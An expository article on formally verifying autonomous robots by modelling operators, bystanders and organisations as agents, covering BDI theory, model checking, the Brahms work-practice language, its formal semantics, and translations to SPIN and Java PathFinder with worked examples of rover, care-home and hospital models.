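# Modelling humans and organisations as agents in the formal verification of autonomous robots

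## Agents, model checking and why people are included in the model

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to establish whether a system, or a model of it, meets a precisely stated requirement. Hardware and software companies use it on computer chips, communication protocols and device drivers. Autonomous robots are harder to verify, partly because much of what a robot does depends on the people around it. Operators give it orders and withdraw them, bystanders walk into its path, and the organisation that runs it has rules about who may command it and when. Since 2005, some computer scientists, the first of them at British universities and NASA, have therefore put people, organisations and the robot's control logic into one model and used software to check every behaviour the model allows. Most of the core studies appeared between 2005 and 2020.

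A robot that works well on its own can still fail when somebody interrupts it, misreads it or gives it a second order before it has finished the first. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes such a fault in a satellite's control program. When a broken fuel line vents and knocks the satellite off its path, the program has to switch valves, work out a new path and go back. If an order to move to a different position arrived during this recovery, the program could try to move to two places at once, although neither response is wrong by itself. The researchers found the fault when they tried and failed to prove that the satellite would always get back to its path.

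More recent cases involve road vehicles. In November 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, recalled its cars over how they handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one car had tried to drive past a rolling police road block. Sometimes the person involved is the vehicle's remote operator, whom a check of the driving software alone would leave out. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, lists a crash that Tesla reported to the US road-safety regulator as a remote operator collision.

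### The belief-desire-intention agent

Researchers usually describe people and robots as agents when they include both in one model. An agent is a program, or a model of a person, machine or institution, that chooses its own actions from the information it has. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent has beliefs (its information about the world, which may be wrong), desires or goals (what it is trying to bring about) and intentions (the plans it has committed to).

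Intentions come from philosophy, where Bratman (1987) treated them as elements of partial plans, with a role in practical reasoning that beliefs and desires together cannot fill. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this theory into a design for a machine. Its starting point is that deliberation takes time, and the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. Plans reduce how much deliberation an agent needs. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting need not keep weighing up everything else she might do that afternoon. She works out how to get there and ignores options that would make her miss it. Her plans are partial, so she can intend to buy a book on the way back without having chosen a route or a credit card. They are also fairly stable, because a plan she reconsidered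 every minute would not save her any thinking.

In the 1988 design, an agent's plans are fairly stable but not fixed. A filter discards options that are incompatible with the agent's existing plans, and an override lets certain events past the filter so that the agent reconsiders. The override is hard to get right, because an agent that is too sensitive reconsiders at every surprise, and one that is not sensitive enough carries on when it should stop. For a robot, an operator's interruption is the kind of event that the override has to let through.

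*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) gave a logic in which intention has equal standing to belief. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) described an architecture for building practical systems, with air traffic management at Sydney airport as the main example. A program that sequences arriving aircraft needs beliefs because no single reading gives it the whole wind field, and desires because it has several objectives that may conflict. It needs intentions for the reason Bratman gave. If it recalculated the landing sequence every time the wind shifted, the wind might shift again before it finished, but if it never recalculated, it would keep following a sequence that no longer worked. The Sydney program kept to a schedule until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could no longer make its assigned time.

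The designer of an agent chooses what will make it give up an intention. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, a blindly committed agent refuses any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent will drop a commitment because of new beliefs, and an open-minded agent will also do so because of new desires. If an order reaches a robot as a new desire, only an open-minded robot will drop its current task because someone asks for another.

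Whatever its commitments, a BDI agent runs one loop over and over: perceive, update beliefs, select a plan, act. A plan from the 2013 article by Fisher and colleagues is homely enough to follow through a cycle. It applies when an agent has the goal of eating, believes that it has money and believes that it has no food; its steps are to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and record the belief that it has eaten. So:

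1. The agent perceives an empty cupboard.
2. It adds to its beliefs that it has no food.
3. It searches its library for plans that serve the goal of eating and whose conditions agree with its beliefs. The shopping plan fits, and the agent adopts it as an intention.
4. It carries out the first step, which sets up a new goal of getting to the shop.

The loop then starts again. Along the way, the agent drops goals it has achieved and intentions that have become impossible. Because it takes one step at a time, new information can arrive between any two steps, and its next action may depend on exactly when that information arrived. The satellite's error came from this dependence on timing, which also makes such faults hard to find by testing.

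### Model checking with one robot and one person

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) point out in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that tests and simulations cannot support reliable conclusions about a whole program, because they examine only part of what it can do. Model checking automatically explores every state a model can reach to see whether a property, which is a requirement written in logic, always holds. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France developed it independently in the early 1980s. The user supplies the property and a model with a finite number of states. The model checker either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, which is a run of the model that breaks it. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) note in *Model Checking* that some people use the method only to find counterexamples.

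In a toy model, a robot arm is either still or moving, and a person is either away or close. The arm starts only when the person is away. At each step, either the arm or the person changes state, but not both.

| State | Arm | Person | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | still | away | the arm starts (to 2) or the person comes close (to 3) |
| 2 | moving | away | the arm finishes (to 1) or the person comes close (to 4) |
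| 3 | still | close | the person steps back (to 1) |
| 4 | moving | close | the arm finishes (to 3) or the person steps back (to 2) |

The model is nondeterministic because states 1, 2 and 4 each have two possible successors. The model checker explores both successors of each state and needs no estimate of how likely the person is to come close.

Properties use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (written G) and "eventually" (written F) to ordinary logic. The obvious safety requirement here is that the arm never moves while the person is close:

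G ¬(moving ∧ close)

The model checker finds no fault if the modelled person stays put, because the arm looks before it starts. When the person can walk, it returns the run 1, 2, 4, in which the arm looks, the arm starts, and the person comes close. If the designer adds a gate that opens only while the arm is still, the step from 2 to 4 disappears, state 4 becomes unreachable, and the property holds in every remaining state.

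Requirements that something good will happen can fail even with the gate in place. For example, "the arm eventually moves" (F moving) fails because the model can alternate between states 1 and 3 for ever, with the person always stepping in before the arm can start. Movement is possible but not inevitable, and some temporal logics have separate operators for the two. A modeller who finds this loop unrealistic can rule it out by assuming that the arm eventually gets its turn, which logicians call a fairness condition. Here it is also an assumption about how a person behaves, so the proof is only as reliable as that assumption.

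Adding a second person turns the four combinations into eight and makes a new kind of error possible. If the arm has no camera and relies on the gate, it stops believing the area is empty when somebody goes in and believes it again when somebody comes out. This belief is always true with one person, but if two go in and one comes out, the arm believes the area is empty and starts with the other person still inside. In their 2013 article, Fisher, Dennis and Webster recommended verifying that an agent never chooses what it believes to be dangerous, because nobody can model the real world completely. They left the accuracy of the beliefs to a separate analysis. That analysis matters here because the arm never starts while believing that someone is close, so it passes the check on its choices but still hits somebody. A model with only one person would not reveal this error.

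Adding people to a model leads to state explosion, because a model with n components of m states each may have mⁿ states. A robot with ten beliefs, each either held or not, has 2¹⁰ or 1,024 belief states. Adding one person of the same complexity gives about a million combinations, and adding two gives about a billion. According to Emerson's part of the 2009 lecture, the simplest method, which stores each state separately, can comfortably handle around a million states. Better methods handle far more by storing large sets of states compactly or by treating interchangeable components as one. The most important remedy is abstraction, which means leaving out detail that doesn't affect the property being checked. Clarke's part of the lecture adds that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, the explosion is unavoidable in the worst case. Modellers who include people therefore have to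 keep them simple.

### The 2005 proposal

Fisher, Pearce and colleagues (2005) had simple models of people in mind in *Towards the Verification of Human-Robot Teams*. The group included Michael Wooldridge and Rafael Bordini, who had worked with Fisher on tools for model checking BDI programs, and Maarten Sierhuis and Willem Visser of NASA's Ames Research Center. NASA was then turning from uncrewed missions to joint teams of astronauts and robots. It had reason to worry about autonomous software because its Remote Agent, which controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for a time, had deadlocked in flight.

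The paper's argument is that if simple forms of human behaviour can be described as agent behaviour, then tools that verify agents should work on people and robots together. The shopping plan above makes this plausible, since it would suit a person about as well as a program. NASA also already had suitable descriptions written in Brahms, a language for modelling how people and machines work together.

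The main example of what to check takes place on Mars. A ground team has given a robot its tasks for the day, which include panoramic photographs at two locations, l1 and l2. An astronaut working with the robot can interrupt it at any time, and tells it to take a panorama at l3 instead. The researchers list properties they would want to hold:

- the robot interrupts its original task as soon as the astronaut suggests the new one;
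- it takes the requested panorama at l3 and nowhere else;
- it resumes the original tasks once the astronaut tells it to;
- panoramas of l1, l2 and l3 are all available eventually.

A model checker is useful here because the order may come at any time. It may come while the robot is driving to l1, halfway through a photograph, or just as it finishes at l2. The model has a branch for each of these cases, while a test team would try only a few.

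The last property on the list is the most instructive because the robot cannot guarantee it alone. The robot returns to l1 and l2 when the astronaut tells it to. If she never does, the photographs never arrive, even though the robot has done everything right. Because the model represents her as an agent with her own beliefs, it can include a run in which she wrongly believes that the robot has gone back to work while it waits at l3 for her instruction. A model checker would return that run as a counterexample. The designers could then have the robot resume by itself, have it report that it is waiting, or make it a mission rule that the astronaut always gives the instruction. That rule is a requirement on a person, so inspecting the robot's code would not have revealed it.

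This was a plan in 2005, and the paper reports no verified team. The researchers expected to reach a level of complexity at which verification would no longer be feasible, and they said that describing team activity accurately was an open problem.

### People do not follow programs

One objection to modelling people as BDI agents is that people forget, improvise, get bored and act for reasons that nobody wrote into a plan library. Fisher and colleagues partly conceded this in 2005, when they wrote that software agents interact by well-defined protocols and people do not. In 2019, Luckcuck and colleagues, including Fisher, left detailed models of human behaviour out of their survey as "beyond the current capabilities of formal methods".

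The model has to include the actions a person might take that affect the property, but it does not have to predict what the person will do. Nondeterminism lets the model include these actions without specifying when or why they happen. The person in the toy model has no motives and can only come close and step back, yet that was enough to expose the fault in the arm. If an "always" property holds when the person may take any of the modelled actions at any moment, it also holds for people who are forgetful or bored, provided that their actions are among those modelled.

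Some evidence from simulation suggests that crude models can find real faults. Luckcuck and colleagues cite work by Sotiropoulos and others, who used a low-fidelity simulation of a robot's surroundings to reproduce all but one of 33 bugs from its field tests. Luckcuck and colleagues tentatively suggest that rough formal models of the environment might do as well. However, people may well be harder to approximate than terrain.

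According to the 2013 article, safety arguments for aircraft usually assume that a pilot with the right information and capabilities will act to keep the aircraft safe, and they rarely go further. This is an implicit and optimistic model of the pilot. Modelling the pilot explicitly as an agent at least allows an engineer to drop the assumption and check which safety properties no longer hold.

However, if the model lets a person do anything at any moment, most "eventually" properties become false, and the model checker produces counterexamples that no engineer will take seriously. The modeller therefore has to restrict what the person can do, and each restriction is an assumption about people that the model checker does not test. The model checker also cannot find an act that the modeller never thought of. For example, none of the toy model's states include somebody climbing over the gate.

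## Describing people and teams in the Brahms language

Anyone modelling people has to decide which acts to include, and the designers of Brahms decided by watching people at work. They began in 1992 at NYNEX, then the telephone company for New York and New England, where a team redesigning jobs had a commercial simulation tool that described work as an idealised sequence of tasks. Sierhuis, Clancey and van Hoof recall in *Brahms*, a paper they wrote later at NASA, that the tool was useful for convincing managers of the savings to expect. It could not represent people who did several jobs at once, helped each other informally or dealt with something because they happened to be there. Researchers from NYNEX and the Institute for Research on Learning, an offshoot of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote a language that could. Clancey explains in *Brahms Research Project* that the name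 was a joke by Dave Torok, one of the designers, and stands for "Business Redesign Agent-based Holistic Modeling System".

The designers called their subject work practice, meaning what people do in a working day, whether or not it is part of a procedure. Clancey, Sachs and colleagues (1998), in an earlier paper also called *Brahms*, give reading mail, meeting over lunch and answering the phone as examples. In their simulations, the modeller describes individuals, and the workflow emerges from their interactions. This suits verification, where nobody yet knows what the team as a whole will do.

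Development moved to NASA's Ames Research Center in 1998. Sierhuis used Brahms to model the Apollo astronauts' work on the Moon and compared the results with mission video and voice transcripts. The designers later made it possible to run the same agents in real time as working software. NASA researchers then observed the officers in Mission Control who send files to and from the International Space Station, modelled their work in Brahms, and turned the model into a program that does the job. In *A Formal Semantics for Brahms* (2011), Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues expected the program's latest release to take over all the officers' routine tasks, about 80% of their workload. This is fair evidence that a description of a person can also serve as a program, at least when the work is routine. The developers no longer had time to test every case before each release, which gave them a practical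 reason for verification.

### What a Brahms model contains

Brahms deliberately models behaviour coarsely. Its basic unit is the activity, which takes time. Waiting for a bus and doing nothing both count as activities. Cognitive models often represent decisions at the scale of milliseconds, which Sierhuis, Clancey and van Hoof (2009), in a book chapter also called *Brahms*, considered far too laborious for simulating a day in the lives of ten people.

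A fact is true of the simulated world, while a belief belongs to one agent and may be wrong. In the 2009 chapter's example, a student believes that a hall is 65 degrees when it is 80. Agents act only on their beliefs. Brahms also has objects, such as fax machines, which by default react directly to facts. Modelling a robot as an object would therefore give it perfect information unless the modeller changed the default.

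The "conclude" statement changes a belief, a fact or both, each with its own probability. For example, a modeller can write that a technician always comes to believe he has shut a valve, but that the valve shuts only nine times in ten.

Two kinds of rule operate on beliefs. An agent uses a thoughtframe to draw a conclusion, such as "it is raining, so I need an umbrella". This takes no simulated time and can change only beliefs. A workframe leads to activities. If an agent's beliefs satisfy the conditions of several workframes, it works on the one with the highest priority. When a workframe with a higher priority becomes available, the agent interrupts its current one and can later resume it exactly where it stopped.

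An activity may have only a name and a duration. *Towards the Formal Verification of Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* (Stocker, 2013) gives the example of an agent that spends 400 units of time digging a hole. No hole exists in the model unless the workframe also concludes that there is one. Other activities contain their own workframes, and the agent remains in the outer activity while it performs an inner one. For example, a scientist waiting for data from a rover is still searching for ice, so news relevant to the search can still change what she does.

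Agents notice facts through detectables. A detectable belongs to a workframe or an activity and works only while the agent is engaged in it, so what an agent can notice depends on what it is doing. The modeller can set the probability of noticing below 100%, to represent someone who sometimes misses an alarm. On noticing the fact, the agent acquires the matching belief, and the modeller chooses what happens to the workframe:

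- "continue" lets it run on;
- "impasse" suspends it until the condition no longer holds;
- "abort" ends it at once;
- "complete" skips the remaining activities but still applies the remaining conclusions.

"Complete" needs care, because an agent may end up believing in the results of work that it skipped.

Agents communicate by passing beliefs. The sender must hold the belief, and the message overwrites whatever the receiver believed about the same thing, so a Brahms agent accepts what it is told unless the modeller builds in doubt. Communication takes time, and a modeller interested in delays can include the telephone and its voicemail as objects, so that a message has no effect until somebody listens to it.

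The geography of a model consists of areas, some inside others, and paths with travel times. Agents automatically know where they are and which other agents and objects are in the same area. When an agent moves to another area, the agents it leaves behind lose their belief about its location, and those in the area it enters learn that it has arrived. Agents elsewhere keep their old belief about its location, whether or not it is correct.

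Agents belong to groups, from which they inherit initial beliefs, activities, workframes and thoughtframes. A group can stand for a job such as flight controller, a department, or the people who meet at the water cooler, and an agent can belong to several. Fisher and colleagues' 2005 example comes from a model of Victoria, a proposed rover mission to the Moon. The group for its science team includes the belief that the rover starts at the edge of a shadow in a certain crater. The science operations team is a subgroup, so its members start with that belief too. Groups also let people and robots share a rule but carry it out differently. In the 2009 chapter, a group of lunar explorers has one workframe for exploring, and the astronauts and robots each have their own version of the activity it calls. Groups do not specify their members' duties, so norms and sanctions need a different kind of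 model.

Brahms represents individuals better than it represents teams. Stocker points out that joint action takes extra work. For three agents to lift something together, the modeller has to make three separate workframes start and finish at the same time, and write further workframes to determine whether the lift succeeded.

### An operator, a robot and a crate

The model below, in simplified Brahms, has an operator in a workshop and a robot that can fetch a crate from a store one minute away. The robot's charging point is in the store. Both agents start in the workshop and correctly believe that the crate is in the store and that the robot has no task. Higher numbers mean higher priority, and every workframe can fire repeatedly.

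```
agent Operator
  workframe ask (priority 2)
    when    crate.location = store and robot.task = none
    do      conclude robot.task = fetch         [belief]
            tell Robot: robot.task = fetch      (5 s)

  workframe wait (priority 1)
    when    crate.location = store and robot.task = fetch
    detect  crate.location = workshop, then abort
    do      wait                                (600 s)

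  thoughtframe delivered
    when    crate.location = workshop
    do      conclude robot.task = none          [belief]

agent Robot
  workframe fetch (priority 1)
    when    robot.task = fetch
    detect  robot.battery = low, then abort
    do      conclude robot.task = fetch         [belief and fact]
            move to store                       (60 s)
            pick up crate                       (10 s)
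            move to workshop                    (60 s)
            put down crate
            conclude robot.task = none          [belief and fact]

  workframe recharge (priority 2)
    when    robot.battery = low
    do      conclude robot.task = none          [belief and fact]
            charge                              (3600 s)
            conclude robot.battery = full       [belief and fact]
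```

The operator comes to believe the robot is fetching before she gives the order, because an agent can pass on only what it already believes. Suppose the battery runs low after 70 seconds, while the robot is picking up the crate. The last three columns give the value of `robot.task`.

| Time (s) | What happens | Fact | Robot believes | Operator believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *ask* fires and the operator starts to give the order | none | none | fetch |
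| 5 | the order arrives; *fetch* and *wait* fire | fetch | fetch | fetch |
| 65 | the robot reaches the store | fetch | fetch | fetch |
| 70 | the robot detects the low battery and aborts *fetch*; *recharge* fires | none | none | fetch |
| 605 | the operator's wait runs out; *wait* fires again | none | none | fetch |
| 3670 | the robot is charged and has nothing to do | none | none | fetch |

From 70 seconds on, the operator's belief is false and nothing in the model corrects it. She cannot see the robot, her only detectable concerns the crate, and the robot has no workframe for telling her anything. When her ten-minute wait ends, she still believes the robot is fetching, so she waits again. She would repeat the order only if she believed the robot had no task. Once charged, the robot correctly believes that it has no task and stays in the store. The crate never arrives, although both agents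 have followed their rules.

The property "the crate is eventually in the workshop" catches this fault. It is harder to state what is wrong with the operator's belief. "The operator is never wrong about the robot's task" is too strong, because it fails in every run: for the first five seconds, she believes that the robot has a task it has not yet heard of. A better requirement is that she does not stay wrong. If *wrong* means that her belief about the task differs from the fact, this is

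G (wrong → F ¬wrong)

The property holds when the battery lasts, because the thoughtframe corrects her belief once the crate arrives. It fails in the run above.

The modeller can repair the model in several ways. If the robot tells the operator that it has dropped the task, she repeats the order, and the robot carries it out after charging. With "impasse" in place of "abort", the robot goes back to the crate by itself and delivers it about an hour late. The modeller could also have the operator conclude after ten minutes that the robot has dropped the task, but that repair relies on an assumption about her patience.

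A simulation in which the battery lasted would reveal none of this.

### Whether Brahms is a BDI language

Most BDI languages would make it easier to program the robot to return to the crate. In AgentSpeak, which Fisher and colleagues could model check by 2005, the programmer writes goals explicitly, and a new goal or a change of belief triggers a plan. Gwendolen, a later BDI language that Dennis and colleagues designed with verification in mind, keeps an achievement goal until the agent believes it has achieved it. A robot whose goal was to have the crate in the workshop would still have that goal after charging. The Brahms robot has only a workframe, and when it aborts the workframe it keeps no record of the work's purpose.

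The omission is deliberate. The designers drew on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argued that plans are resources people use when they act, not what produces the action. Her view differs from Bratman's, in which a plan settles what a person will do. The designers inferred that people often form goals in the course of an activity. They also noted that some activities, such as answering the phone, may not serve the task at hand. Sierhuis (2007) summarises this position in its title, *"It's Not Just Goals All the Way Down" – "It's Activities All the Way Down"*.

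Researchers who call Brahms "BDI-like" disagree about how it represents desires. In their NASA paper, Sierhuis and colleagues count desires among the agent's beliefs, whereas their 2009 chapter lists "no explicit desires" as a feature of the language. Stocker finds desires in the conditions of workframes, so an agent desires to do the work when its beliefs satisfy a condition. On that reading, the robot in the example desires to recharge simply because it believes that its battery is low, and wanting to do something is the same as having a rule for doing it.

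Stocker's more cautious statement, that Brahms only takes inspiration from the BDI architecture, seems right. Beliefs are the same kind of thing in both, and a workframe that an agent has suspended and will resume has much of the stability that Bratman looked for in intentions. But Brahms has no desires, which limits the properties that a model checker can test. Properties about what an agent believes or does are easy to write, but "the robot never gives up a goal that it could still achieve" can't be checked unless the modeller adds the goal by hand, for instance as a belief about what remains to be done. The omission may be an advantage in models of people, because an observer can record what people do more reliably than what they want.

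### The formal semantics of 2011

A model checker needs an exact definition of which states can follow from a given one. Brahms had a formal grammar, which determines whether a program is well formed, but no formal semantics to define what the program does. In their 2009 chapter, Sierhuis and colleagues remarked that somebody could develop a formal semantics "if desired". Until Stocker and colleagues developed one in 2011, the only complete definition of how Brahms programs behave was the simulator's code. Their operational semantics consists of rules for moving from one state to the next, which translators from Brahms to model checkers could then follow.

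The state of an agent has nine parts:

⟨name, current thoughtframe, current workframe, stage, beliefs, facts, time, thoughtframes, workframes⟩

The stage determines which rules can apply next. The current workframe includes a stack of the instructions the agent has yet to carry out, with the time left on the top one, so a half-finished activity is part of the state. The last two parts are the sets of rules available to the agent. A separate description of the whole system contains all the agents, the agent whose turn it is, the system's own beliefs, the facts and the global time.

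On its turn, an agent goes through its thoughtframes, then its detectables, then its workframes. The scheduler waits until every agent is either busy with an activity or idle. It then moves the global clock straight to the moment when the first activity will end. If the current time is T and the busy agents have t₁, …, tₙ seconds left, the new time is

T′ = T + min(t₁, …, tₙ)

In the crate example, suppose a battery object has a 70-second activity, after which it creates the fact that the battery is low. At 5 seconds, the robot has 60 seconds of driving left, the battery has 65 seconds left and the operator has 600 seconds of waiting left, so the clock jumps forward 60 seconds, to 65. The robot then starts a ten-second activity while the battery has five seconds left, so the next jump is to 70. Because nothing changes between these moments, a model checker does not need a separate state for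 every second. The simulation ends when every agent is idle.

The nondeterminism remains even with jumping. When two workframes tie for the highest priority, Brahms picks one at random. Durations can also be random. In the 2009 chapter, a study activity lasts between 30 minutes and two hours, so it has 5,401 possible durations in whole seconds. For simplicity, the 2011 paper leaves out the probabilities attached to beliefs.

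A typical rule, *Wf_Suspend*, handles interruptions. It applies when an agent has a current workframe and the agent's beliefs satisfy the condition of another whose priority is more than 0.3 higher. The agent then stops the current workframe and returns a copy, containing the unfinished instructions, to its set of workframes with 0.2 added to the priority. Programmers assign priorities as whole numbers, so the fractions only settle ties. A new workframe cannot interrupt a current one of equal priority, and a suspended workframe runs before new ones of the same priority. In the paper's example, a student called Alex has 1,200 seconds left of a 3,000-second study session when he becomes hungry enough to go to a restaurant. The rule stores the session with that time still to run.

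The 2011 rule for aborting a workframe, *Det_Abort*, differs from the designers' account in the 2009 chapter, although Sierhuis worked on both. In the chapter, an agent reacts to a belief that matches a detectable, even if the corresponding fact is absent. The 2011 rule instead checks the facts and then adds them to the agent's beliefs. If a colleague wrongly tells the operator that the crate is already in the workshop, she stops waiting at once according to the chapter, but under the 2011 rule she waits the full ten minutes because no fact matches her detectable. A simulator that followed the chapter and a model checker that followed the 2011 rule could therefore give different results for the same model whenever an agent had been misinformed.

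## Translating agent models for a model checker

No standard model checker accepts Brahms as input, so researchers have had to connect the two. They can rewrite the model in the model checker's language, or they can run a Brahms simulator through every possible choice, record the result as a graph and give the graph to a model checker. If the agents are programs in a BDI language, researchers can run those programs directly inside the model checker. These approaches differ in speed, in the properties they can test, and in how far the user has to trust the software that connects the model to the model checker.

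### From Brahms to PROMELA

SPIN is a model checker that Bell Laboratories first developed in the 1980s, and its users write models in a language called PROMELA. In 2012, Stocker, Dennis, Dixon and Fisher published BrahmsToPromela, an automatic translator that was the first tool for model checking Brahms. Stocker described it in full in the 2013 thesis.

PROMELA has no strings, objects or method calls, so the translator turns nearly everything in a Brahms model into numbers. Each agent and object becomes a process, and another process acts as the scheduler. A workframe becomes a row of numbers. The first six record its identifier, whether its conditions hold, its priority, whether it can repeat, and two technical flags. The rest represent its remaining steps. A positive number gives the seconds left in an activity, and a negative number is a code for a change of belief, a message or a move.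 In an example from the 2011 semantics, a student breaks off studying with 1,200 seconds left, so the row for that workframe would end in 1200. The translator also has to avoid fractions, so it multiplies the programmer's priorities by ten, and the 0.2 that the semantics adds to a suspended workframe's priority becomes 2.

The clock jumps forward as it does in the semantics, where the agents act concurrently between jumps. A literal translation would have made SPIN explore every interleaving of their steps, so the translator makes the agents act one at a time in a fixed order. This greatly reduces the number of states, but if an operator withdraws a command in the same second as the robot acts on it, SPIN examines only one of the two possible orders.

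The translation stores beliefs as arrays. In a model where a robot looks after a man called Bob, `Robot_askedForFood[BobID]` is the robot's belief about whether Bob has asked for food, and `fact_askedForFood[BobID]` is the truth. Every agent and object has an entry for every attribute of every other, including useless ones such as the clock's belief about whether the house has asked for food. With n agents and objects and a attributes, the model contains an² beliefs and an facts, so doubling the number of agents and objects quadruples the number of beliefs. Each state of Bob's model takes up about 18 kilobytes.

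The arrays can express what the robot believes about Bob, but not nested beliefs, such as what the robot believes that Bob believes. Nested beliefs matter in teamwork. The astronaut in the 2005 proposal wrongly thought that her robot had gone back to work, and to correct her, a robot needs a belief about her belief. A modeller can invent an attribute, such as `astronaut.thinksRobotIsWorking`, and give the robot a belief about that. However, nothing links the attribute to what the astronaut actually believes, so the modeller has to keep them consistent. Comparing two agents' beliefs about the same thing is easier. In a hospital model, for example, Stocker required the robot's belief about each patient's medicine to match the doctor's or be blank.

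The translation leaves out or simplifies several parts of Brahms. Each activity has a fixed duration instead of a range. Group activities and broadcasts are missing, although a modeller can build a broadcast out of other statements. Where Brahms would randomly pick an agent that fits a description, the translator picks the first one it finds.

The treatment of probabilities is less clear. The translator's rules leave them out, so an uncertain update always happens. Yet Stocker lists uncertain updates among the sources of nondeterminism in the performance tests, which suggests that SPIN explores both outcomes. If the translator does leave out probabilities, a valve that shuts only nine times in ten will always shut in the model, and the check will miss the dangerous case. Exploring both outcomes would reveal the failure, but would not distinguish a fault that occurs one time in ten from one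 that occurs one time in a million.

### A home helper, a hospital ward and a rover

Bob has dementia and lives with a helper robot and an "intelligent" house, which is also modelled as an agent. A care worker comes when they call, and another agent decides whether and when a fire starts. Bob watches television until he is hungry or needs the toilet. After using the toilet, he has two workframes of equal priority: in one he remembers to flush, and in the other he forgets. SPIN explores both, so the model includes forgetfulness without having to explain why people forget. The robot brings Bob's medicine and checks every hour whether he has taken it. After two reminders, the robot tells the house, which calls the care worker.

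Stocker wrote eleven properties for this home. Nine held outright, including that the robot warns Bob of a fire and that his food arrives within an hour. The tenth was that the care worker reaches Bob within two hours of a call, which held only if her other duties took less than two hours. This result concerns staffing, so checking the robot alone could not have produced it. Stocker made the last property false on purpose to check that the tool did not approve everything, and SPIN found a counterexample after 421 seconds. For each of the nine properties that held outright, SPIN took between 30 seconds and 14 minutes and stored between 34,000 and 138,000 states. These times are only a rough guide, because a later comparison in the thesis gives a total of about five minutes for ten properties.

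One property was there to support another. "If Bob is on the toilet, it is eventually flushed" is true in a model where Bob never goes, so Stocker also checked that he does go. The medicine properties needed similar care. The English version of one is that if Bob has not taken his medicine, the house will believe that he has not. The formula is

F (not taken → house believes not taken)

This holds as soon as there is a single moment at which Bob has taken his medicine, even if he misses the next dose and the house never finds out. The formula that matches the English is

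G (not taken → F house believes not taken)

SPIN's verdict was correct for the formula it received, but that formula asks for much less than a carer would want.

The hospital model has twelve agents: two nurses, a doctor, five patients, a robot and three digital assistants that remind the staff of their duties. A nurse can turn a patient only with the robot's help, and a patient survives a heart attack only if the doctor, the robot and a nurse all arrive in time. All eleven properties held in the end, including that nobody waits more than an hour to be turned and that no patient dies. SPIN also confirmed that one patient "eventually" has a heart attack. That operator means the attack happens in every run, although Stocker describes it as something that may or may not happen.

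The first check that the low-water alarm never sounds failed. When a water jug ran low, the robot took it away to fill it, but the patient did not notice and went on drinking. The robot recorded the jug as full, and the patient's next sip overwrote this with the old, low level. After Stocker fixed this, the check failed again because the monitor could time only one patient's jug and two were running low together. Both faults were in the model, and neither concerned the robot's decisions. Much of the early benefit of checking a model of people seems to come from finding such faults.

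Because memory was limited, Stocker could include only three moments at which the heart attack might begin. Tests with agents that only count show what used the memory. For each step of a count, the first version of the translation stored about 54 states and an improved version about 38, although a hand-written PROMELA program needs one. Most of the extra states differed only in loop counters and other bookkeeping. The tool reached its limit with five agents that could each add one to a counter, or not, in each of five rounds. Including the start, their counters can show only 1⁵ + 2⁵ + … + 6⁵ = 12,201 combinations of values at the ends of the rounds, so the encoding used far more memory than the agents' choices did. Messages also added unexpectedly many states. An object that counted to 1,000 needed 124,271 states, and 330,272 when it also sent each number to one agent. The improvements cut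 the hospital model's states by about a quarter, from 231,000 to 172,000 for most properties, but left the number for the model of Bob's home almost unchanged.

*Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations* (2020), by Webster, Dennis and colleagues including Stocker and Sierhuis, models the kind of team that the 2005 proposal was meant for. The rover in their Brahms model has several possible activities, including helping an astronaut who is working outside, and must decide at each moment which is most important. A second agent represents the astronaut's predicted behaviour. The researchers simulated the model in Brahms, translated it to PROMELA and checked mission and safety requirements with SPIN.

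### Running a simulator through every choice

In *A Synergistic and Extensible Framework for Multi-Agent System Verification* (2013), Hunter, Raimondi and colleagues, including Stocker and Neha Rungta of NASA, avoided most of the bookkeeping states. They wrote a Brahms simulator in Java that follows the 2011 semantics and ran it inside Java PathFinder. This program, from NASA's Ames Research Center, executes Java code, saves its state wherever the code could continue in several ways, and goes back to try each of them.

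The researchers had to specify which choices Java PathFinder should explore. To decide whether an update with a certainty of 70% takes place, the simulator draws a number from 1 to 99. Java PathFinder would normally create a branch for each of the 99 numbers, so the researchers made it create only two, one with the update and one without. When workframes tie for the highest priority, it tries each of them. For an activity of variable length, it can try every duration in the range. To save time, the user can limit it to the shortest, median and longest durations, but the search then doesn't cover everything the model allows.

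The result is a graph. Each node holds the agents' beliefs and the facts, and each edge is a change, labelled with its probability. The framework exports the graph to three model checkers, which test different kinds of property:

- SPIN tests what happens in every run, such as "the pilot always corrects a stall in time".
- NuSMV tests what remains possible from each state, such as "whatever has happened so far, the pilot can still recover".
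- PRISM calculates probabilities and time bounds, such as the chance that the pilot notices a stall within a minute.

Hunter and colleagues were also working on an export to MCMAS, a model checker for strategic properties, which describe what some agents can bring about no matter what the others do.

They ran both tools on Bob's home, using the same computer. The memory figures come from Stocker's account of the comparison.

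| | BrahmsToPromela | Java PathFinder, then SPIN |
|---|---|---|
| Time for ten properties | about 5 minutes | about 1 minute |
| States | 137,545 for one of the largest checks | 7,792 in Java PathFinder, 511 in the graph |
| Memory | 1,011 MB for that check | 110 MB |

Java PathFinder took 54 seconds to build the graph, and SPIN then checked all ten properties in two seconds. Checking further properties of the same model therefore adds very little time.

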